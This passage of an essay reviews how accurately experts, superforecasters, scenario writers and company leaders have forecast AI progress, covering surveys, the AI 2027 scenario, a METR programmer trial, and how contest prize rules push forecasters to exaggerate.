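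The 80% time horizon is a stricter version of METR's measure, for tasks that a system completes four times out of five. When the panel forecast it in April and May 2026, the longest on record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians. Todd dates the same result to April. Panel members had therefore started from an outdated figure, as the AI Digest entrants did with revenue and hacking. Todd had forecast 6 hours and still thought in October that this was on track. If so, the panel's medians would be little more than half the final value.

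The forecasts of AI's use at work were also low, but this was because the panel was given too low a starting figure. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the true share at 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had given forecasters a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper whose later version implied 4.1% for November 2024. The panel expected use to double, but if the later figures are comparable, it grew by about 40%, so forecasters overestimated growth even though their final figure was too low. This question is therefore poor evidence that they underestimate how fast people adopt AI.

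Some of the panel's caution was justified. Most members expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd chose a handful of questions instead of scoring the whole panel, and the results cover only eighteen months of fast progress.

### What the panel changed in 2026

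In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

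The superforecasters had started lower and moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the two groups. By then they expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. They expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Todd's ranking therefore fits the forecasts made in 2025 better than those made in 2026. But about three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

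Both groups still expected AGI to be decades away. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

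### A problem for 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in the subject. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

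In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. The median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was 28 years too late. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. Those surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2037, which was still far too late.

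LEAP's forecasters did better than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey but were also surprised. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public made in August and September 2025, only a year before the event. Their question set a lower bar, because AI needed only to help substantially with a solution. The experts' median was still 10% by 2027, and the other groups gave similar forecasts. Todd gave 7%. A quarter of the experts thought there was at least an even chance by 2030.

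Some of LEAP's low forecasts may have reflected the prize's award procedure. The rules require at least two years between publication and award, and the one award so far took more than seven. Many panellists with low forecasts argued that this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. If the panel's question depends on the prize, it could resolve years after the solution, and these forecasters would have been right about the delay but wrong about how soon the problem would be solved. A delay of a few years is too short to justify a forecast of 2054.

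### Forecasts from 2016 to 2022

These misses continue a pattern that goes back at least to 2021. In the middle of that year, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores from superforecasters at Hypermind. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it rose to 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. They predicted about half of the actual gain on MMLU and a seventh of the gain on MATH.

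Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters had, and believed that most other researchers were more conservative still. Steinhardt's forecasts for the next year were more accurate. The July 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so the MATH forecast was slightly high and the MMLU forecast somewhat low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated forecasters in the exercise, which for Steinhardt can only refer to this second round. The superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Machine-learning researchers seem to have learned more from one large surprise than the superforecasters did, although the evidence is limited to two benchmarks and mostly one researcher.

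An older survey gives a more balanced result. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their answers in 2023 and judged them "just right". They dated six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds, where AI still had not beaten the best human players. They had even named 2023 as the year AI would write a good school history essay.

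The errors that cancelled out differed by field. Planned Obsolescence notes that the researchers overestimated AI progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. Alexander could grade only the milestones that had happened or were overdue. The researchers' date of 2066 for top-journal mathematics therefore did not count against them in 2023, though it would now.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. In three cases AI had already done what they were asked to forecast, such as winning at poker against professionals, and Alexander considers whether these items confused them. But ChatGPT came out three months after the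 survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had placed between four and ten years away. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd attributes part of the error to expecting fast progress to slow down. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, although expecting a return to the average is usually sensible after an exceptional result.

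The panel's forecasts of time horizons fit this explanation. The experts expected a rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December, or one doubling about every seven months. They did not expect eight hours until 2030, which implies that the pace then falls to one doubling every 29 to 39 months. The superforecasters' date of 2028 also implies a slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months. These figures are medians from separate questions, so together they may not represent any one person's view. Still, a time horizon has no maximum score that would force it to level off. The experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro also slow down, with slightly more than one doubling in the four years after 2026.

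An expected slowdown can't explain why the 2021 forecasts for MATH were too low, because progress on the benchmark had not been fast. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that researchers would need better algorithms to make substantial progress. Extrapolating that trend would also have produced a forecast that was far too low.

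Todd also admits to reading an exponential trend as a straight line. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first gain as two percentage points would expect 10% to become only 12% in the same time. The resulting errors would be small at first and very large later. The same mistake may have affected the tournament's spending forecasts. In 2022, both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

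Some people who were thinking exponentially still forecast too low. Many AI Digest respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. The doubling rule also cannot hold as a benchmark score approaches 100%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. This is encouraging, but it is one person's experience over less than a year.

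Reliance on base rates, meaning how often similar things happened in the past, would explain the LEAP panel's Millennium Prize forecasts well. Panelists who gave low forecasts often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027 is about 9%, rising to about 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' medians were 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, but these medians imply that AI would barely change the chance of a solution by the end of 2030. For 2040, the same calculation gives 46% and the experts said 60%, which suggests they expected AI to matter eventually.

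Relying on base rates had served forecasters well elsewhere. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change was hard to beat because most rare events did not happen. Base rates predict well while the process that produced them continues, but the record of human mathematicians working without AI was a poor guide to what AI would do.

Distrust of benchmarks explains only some of the low forecasts. Many panellists with high forecasts cited AI's Olympiad gold medals and its progress on FrontierMath. Those with low forecasts replied that a talented student or researcher could solve such problems with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems needed new concepts. Some thought that language models could never supply such concepts and that AI would need a new architecture. Todd also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and original discoveries. This reasoning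 explains why people who knew about the test results still gave a low chance to AI solving a Millennium problem. It doesn't explain why they underestimated the test scores themselves, since a forecaster can think a benchmark meaningless and still predict its score correctly.

Alexander suggests that many experts have no real model of when a milestone will arrive, so they choose a distance that sounds reasonable. An old joke in the field, known as Platt's law, is that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone in Grace's surveys moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had kept it a fixed distance away. The answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was 2054, almost exactly thirty years away. Choosing a distance that sounds reasonable would explain why researchers looked well informed in 2016 and badly informed in 2022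 while giving similar answers. It also means that their apparent optimism or pessimism can depend on when the breakthrough comes.

Superforecasters' caution does not seem to be simply a matter of temperament. They expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. They were also the most optimistic group about AI's progress in forecasting, their own speciality. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat superforecasters on that benchmark in 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. Drawing level falls short of beating them, but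 the superforecasters, who knew the work best, gave the date closest to the truth.

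## Public predictions by scenario writers, companies and study observers

The contests and panels provide little evidence that people who know AI well expect too much of it, but the public predictions of such people provide more. A well-known scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred, and company leaders have missed their own deadlines. Before a trial of AI programming tools, economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves all expected a benefit that did not appear.

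### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. In the story, AI takes over nearly all programming at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027. It then speeds up its own development and about a year later is far better than the best humans at every mental task. In the ending that the authors considered more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

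*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that its story can be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did this in February 2026 with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

Company valuations show roughly how the grading works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two to three months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, reaching that value in October. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a multiplier between a third and a half. Lifland gave the exact grade for valuation as 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

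Averaged over all categories, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 the authors revised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. The table shows the main results from February.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
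| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising from an assumed level in April 2025 | Only about that starting level by the end of 2025 |

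The result for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The graph the authors originally shared contained an error, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve in that graph predicted.

The authors graded the uplift in the last row at just 17% of the predicted pace, but they were wrong more about how useful AI already was than about how quickly it would improve. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its trial of programming tools when the scenario was written.

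Several measures have since caught up with the scenario. By spring 2026, valuations were close to the $1 trillion it described. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from new METR estimates that in November AI was speeding up AI progress as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

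Other parts of the story still look premature. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said their largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, and AI Digest's entrants had also overestimated public concern. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026. It had apparently not done so in reality, and the leading American companies had weaker security than the story's OpenBrain.

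### The most likely year and the median

The scenario was never its authors' median forecast, so a grade below 100% does not necessarily mean that they were too optimistic. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by publication, but they kept the dates, partly because changing them would have meant a lot of rewriting. The whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

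The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. If this forecaster writes a story in which AGI arrives in 2027, there is a 75% chance that it will arrive later than in the story.

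According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If the scenario reaches AGI in mid-2027, a median of mid-2028 corresponds to about 70% of the scenario's pace, and a median of mid-2031 to about 36%. On this rough calculation, the grades of 65% and 75% are close to what Kokotajlo's median implied and about double what Lifland's did. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but progress in the scenario accelerates sharply in 2027. Success with the 2025 numbers therefore can't confirm that acceleration, which is the part of the scenario that matters most.

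Several newspapers mistakenly compared the most likely year the scenario writers gave in 2025 with the medians they gave in early 2026, which made the writers' change of mind look larger than it was.

A scenario also differs from a forecast in that it has to include specific details, even when each one is unlikely. Lifland gave the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%, but any other specific choice would also have been unlikely. The writers also could not simply choose the most likely outcome for every month, because the story would then have no dramatic events and be too calm. An event with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening within two years.

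In 2021 Lifland's median date for transformative AI was about 2060. He had deliberately allowed for optimism bias, assuming that people drawn to AI and AI safety tend to expect it too soon. In 2022 he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he moved his median to about 2050. The allowance had probably made his forecasts worse, at least on benchmarks.

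### Company leaders' deadlines

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, and that their productivity would rise as long as AI could not do every part of the job.

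He did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant all the code in the world, he was almost certainly wrong. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that companies put into use. These are a chatbot's estimates from industry surveys, but even a large error would leave the true figure far below 90%.

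The prediction did better at Anthropic itself. In the autumn of 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumed that Amodei had meant only his own company, and still doubted that he was right. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). If Redwood's doubt and Cherny's figure were both right, the 90% forecast came true at Anthropic a few months late, and the bolder one for March 2026 came true on time. However, the evidence for this is a statement by someone who sells the tool.

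A year after the speech, a technology blogger revisited the prediction in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He had expected to make fun of it, but he thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of new code. He objected that much of this code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. AI can therefore write a large share of new code without replacing the same share of programmers' work.

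Amodei has made a similar distinction. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it a very weak test. Writing 90% of the lines of code is much easier than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include setting up systems, testing features and writing memos. Even if AI did all of today's tasks, engineers might have new work managing it.

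Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that in 2025 the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks famous predictions, counts this as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That verdict is strict, because Altman wrote only that this "may" happen. He was about right for programming and too early for most other office work. General-purpose agents were slow to gain users in 2025, but programming agents spread quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite Anthropic's report in September 2025 that Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) later put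 the rate at more than $2.5 billion.

The website also records a failed prediction by Elon Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The evidence from that year contradicts his prediction under any interpretation.

Todd concludes that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. Someone who heard "six months" and assumed six to eighteen would have done well. This rule fits Amodei's 90% forecast, at least at Anthropic. But a delay from six months to eighteen can matter a lot to a business deciding what to buy this year, even if it makes little difference to someone preparing for the next decade.

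The largest predictions have not yet been resolved. In the same speech in March 2025, Amodei said he was 70 to 80% confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this prediction about a 6% chance, using its own definition of powerful AI.

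### A trial with experienced programmers

The clearest case of experts expecting too much of AI comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 and published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

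| Forecast or result | Time per task with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 times |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 times |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less | 1.32 times |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 times |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 times |

The programmers knew the work best and made the least optimistic forecast, but they still expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. More surprisingly, they still believed afterward that it had saved them time. Most people who report that AI makes them faster have no measurement to check this against.

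The sample was small, and these programmers had unusually little to gain from AI because they already knew their projects well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites other studies that found productivity gains of 26% in software development and 14 to 15% in customer support, with smaller gains on tasks that need deeper reasoning. Although the trial is therefore weak evidence about programmers in general, it is strong evidence that economists and AI experts can badly misjudge a practical effect.

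METR's follow-up study, published in February 2026, was more favourable to AI. Lifland and colleagues report that it found programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The measured speed-up was still smaller than programmers in the original study had predicted for early 2025.

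Estimates for Anthropic's own staff are much higher. In an internal survey in April 2026, employees estimated that AI sped up their programming by a factor of about four on average. Seven months earlier, the average was 1.25. Kokotajlo suspects that they overestimate the speed-up, and he puts it at about two for programmers at leading AI companies. In July, METR (2026) estimated a factor of 2.33 to 2.66 for Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they produced, assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. But METR warned that AI may write longer code to do the same job, and that some of the extra code may have little value.

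By November METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate covers the progress of a whole company, so it isn't directly comparable with the time one programmer takes to finish a task. But it suggests that the experts who expected a large benefit in early 2025 were wrong mainly about when and where it would appear.

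The trial shows why capability and practical effect should be forecast separately. A model can score well on SWE-bench Verified and still slow down an expert who has to explain a large project to it and check its work. Someone who infers a time saving from the test score will then expect too much, even if the score is accurate. Practical effects can also exceed forecasts. For example, AI Digest's entrants and the superforecasters both underestimated revenue.

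### Which predictions get a grade

AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only one of those five had come true. The four that failed were those by Amodei, Altman and Musk, and one from 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The correct prediction was for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

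Five results are too few to support a general conclusion. If they were independent, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The predictions are also famous partly because they were extreme. Bold predictions with early deadlines are settled first, while the website still lists as pending the AI researcher Yann LeCun's cautious prediction that human-level AI is a decade away.

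Hinton's prediction shows how much the grading rule matters. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The website counts this as a miss because AI did not replace radiologists, whose number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his career advice but does not directly test his claim about how well AI would read scans, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software matched them at it.

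The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them all the next year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) page lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half, more than double the rate for the loudest predictions. The latest graded list did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

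Because the list is fixed in advance, no one can leave out the failures afterwards, but the writers still choose the questions and grade themselves. Some grades look generous. In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American chart or Spotify's list of the year's top hits. They marked this prediction correct, citing a song that appeared before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

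A success rate is also a poor measure of optimism. Some of the report's correct predictions were sceptical, such as one that self-driving cars would remain largely experimental in 2019. By a rough count, ten of the 23 misses were predictions of models, products or scientific results that did not arrive in time. Only one miss was clearly too pessimistic. The writers expected investment in humanoid robots to fade, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

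This imbalance is partly built into the format. If someone predicts that an event will happen within a year, the prediction can fail only by being too early. When AI does something that nobody thought to predict, it isn't listed as a miss. Todd points out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". This bold prediction succeeded, but it is not among AI Forecast Ledger's eleven.

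Wider collections also include predictions that were too pessimistic about AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Jessica Taylor's 2023 guess that AI would still fail in 2025 at some word puzzles that are easy for people. Taylor later marked the guess false and admitted underestimating the progress of language models.

The choice of items affects the grade for *AI 2027* as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo get about 65% by averaging over categories. Averaging the same 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year to be only about a month late. The August 2026 grading omitted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included a large miss on SWE-bench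 Verified. Dropping old items is reasonable in a test of the current pace, but part of the improvement since February may come from the change in items.

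## How prize rules treat a cautious middle estimate

A middle estimate, like Todd's forecasts between the old trend in AI progress and the faster new one, avoids a large error whichever trend continues. Whether it is a good contest entry depends on how the organisers score errors and award prizes. Depending on the rules, it can be the best possible answer or no better than a bolder one, and if only first place earns a prize, it may have almost no chance of winning.

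### Ten entrants and one event

Suppose ten people forecast an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Nine report 70% and the tenth reports 100%. The tenth has a worse expected Brier score, 0.30 against 0.21, and would earn less on average if the organisers paid everyone according to their score. But if only the best score wins a prize, the tenth entrant wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If the tenth had also reported 70%, all ten would have tied, each with a 10% chance of the prize. Instead, the other nine now have about a 3% chance each.

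If a second entrant also switches to 100%, the two have a 35% chance each, still much better than 10%. Entrants can keep gaining by switching until seven report 100% and three report 0%, hoping to win if the event does not happen. Each then has exactly a 10% chance, and no entrant can improve it by changing only their own answer. Although all ten still believe 70% and the mean of their reports is 70%, the median is 100%, so an organiser who publishes the median would make the group look certain.

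### A benchmark with two likely results

Now suppose the best score on a benchmark will be either 40% or 80% at the end of the year, with equal chance, depending on whether a new training method works. For a forecast of r, the expected squared error is

½(r − 40)² + ½(80 − r)² = (r − 60)² + 400,

which is smallest at the midpoint, 60. The expected absolute error is ½(r − 40) + ½(80 − r) = 20 for every forecast from 40 to 80, so the midpoint is no better or worse than the others. The last two columns of the table show the chance of winning a single prize for the closest forecast, with ties broken at random.

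| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of winning if nine rivals say 60 | Chance if seven rivals say 60, one says 50 and one says 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 400 | 20 | 10% | 0% |
| 61 | 401 | 20 | 50% | 0% |
| 70 | 500 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 80 | 800 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

If everyone else forecasts the midpoint between the two likely results, a forecaster who moves just one point toward either result wins half the time. Once rivals have moved toward both results, the midpoint can't win, and the safest way to compete is to forecast one of the two results exactly.

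How much a prize distorts forecasts depends on how probability is spread across the possible outcomes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three forecasters all report 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one moves just below 0.5 while the others stay, that forecaster wins almost half the time, but moving all the way to 0 wins only a quarter of the time. In this case the prize encourages entrants to avoid the crowd but not to make extreme forecasts.

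Contests that require a whole distribution let forecasters express two-way uncertainty directly. For example, the benchmark's possible scores could be divided into five bands, centred on 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. One forecaster puts 45% on each end band and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other three. Another puts 60% on the middle band, 15% on each band next to it and 5% on each end band. If the result falls in either end band, the first forecast has a logarithmic score of 0.80 and the second has 3.00 (lower is better). Even a forecast of 20% on each band would score 1.61. All three forecasts have a median of 60, so a contest that requires only the median would score them the same.

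### Why competitors exaggerate

The ten-entrant example is a simple case of a general result. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied two forecasters who care about their own score and beating each other. They found that a forecaster who wants to beat the other should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

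Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, the same forecaster would expect an 80% chance of winning.

A forecaster who reports the true probability can have no chance of winning a contest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can win only by reporting 0% or 100%, which would give her an even chance.

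Forecasters who exaggerate to win a contest can look overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision-maker who takes competitors' forecasts at face value will also seem overconfident, but one who knows about the incentive to exaggerate can correct for it. Narrow or extreme contest forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what entrants believe.

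Competition can even improve the average forecast. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, analysed a prize for the closest estimate of a quantity when forecasters have both shared and private information. Honest forecasters all rely partly on the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight. Competitors exaggerate their private information, which makes their average more accurate. This is little help to someone who wants to know what each forecaster thinks, and Witkowski and colleagues note that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat a simple average in practice.

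Some winners have said that they did not submit their real forecasts. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, held on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) describes a similar case in the blog's own contest on general events, which had 508 entrants and 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, looked for outcomes that few others would predict. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher forecasts on all these questions than he would have given on each alone, since for him "last place was no worse than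 second". Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, who came eighth, wrote on the entry form that his answers were deliberately overconfident because he wanted only to maximise his chance of winning.

But Skerry, one of the two entrants who shared third place, had forecast a quiet year and had probably given more weight than most to "no change". A cautious forecast can stand out when most entrants expect dramatic change.

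### How often the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone reports honestly, the winner may not be among the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 entrants. The entrants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was too high or too low at random. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won.

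The best entrants lose because they all give nearly the same answers and therefore get nearly the same score. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and the score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. Over 100 questions, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. With hundreds of less accurate entrants, a few will score well below 25 by luck. Aldous expects a winning score of about 23.

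Comparing two people directly is more reliable. In the simulation, someone whose typical error was 5 points smaller than a rival's scored better about three-quarters of the time. The paradox also weakens when all the forecasters are less accurate. If their errors range from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters do win more often, though less often than one might expect.

Aldous warns that the simulation treats the entrants' errors as independent, whereas real entrants read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. In another version, half the entrants always guessed too high and half too low. Very accurate entrants then tended to win when the outcomes were balanced, but when outcomes fell mostly on one side, some of the biased entrants beat them by luck. This is a particular risk in a contest on AI because its questions share causes. Someone who guessed high on everything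 may win in a year of fast progress, and someone who guessed low may win in a slow year.

Returning winners give a rough idea of how much luck was involved in the blog's contest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), five of the top 15 from 2022 entered again and scored better than 88% of entrants on average. They were clearly skilled, but not enough to expect a prize. The average of all the entrants' forecasts, a kind of middle estimate, beat 84% of individual entrants in 2022 and 95% in 2023, but would not have won a prize in either year.

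Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured how much a perfect forecaster could gain by giving dishonest answers. Their simulated contest had five questions about quantities, 30 other entrants and prizes for the top three. If all entrants were equally good, each would have a 9.7% chance of a prize. The perfect forecaster's chance was 13.5% with honest answers, 16.2% after distorting one answer and 17.3% after distorting two. Distorting a single answer helped much less once there were about ten questions. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had eleven, but because their outcomes were related, it may have been closer to the five-question case.

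### When hedging helps and when honesty is nearly best

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty is not always the best strategy in a contest with many questions, although forecasting researchers have often assumed that enough questions would make it so. They also show that a forecaster who is far ahead can have a better chance of winning a single prize with a cautious estimate than with an honest one.

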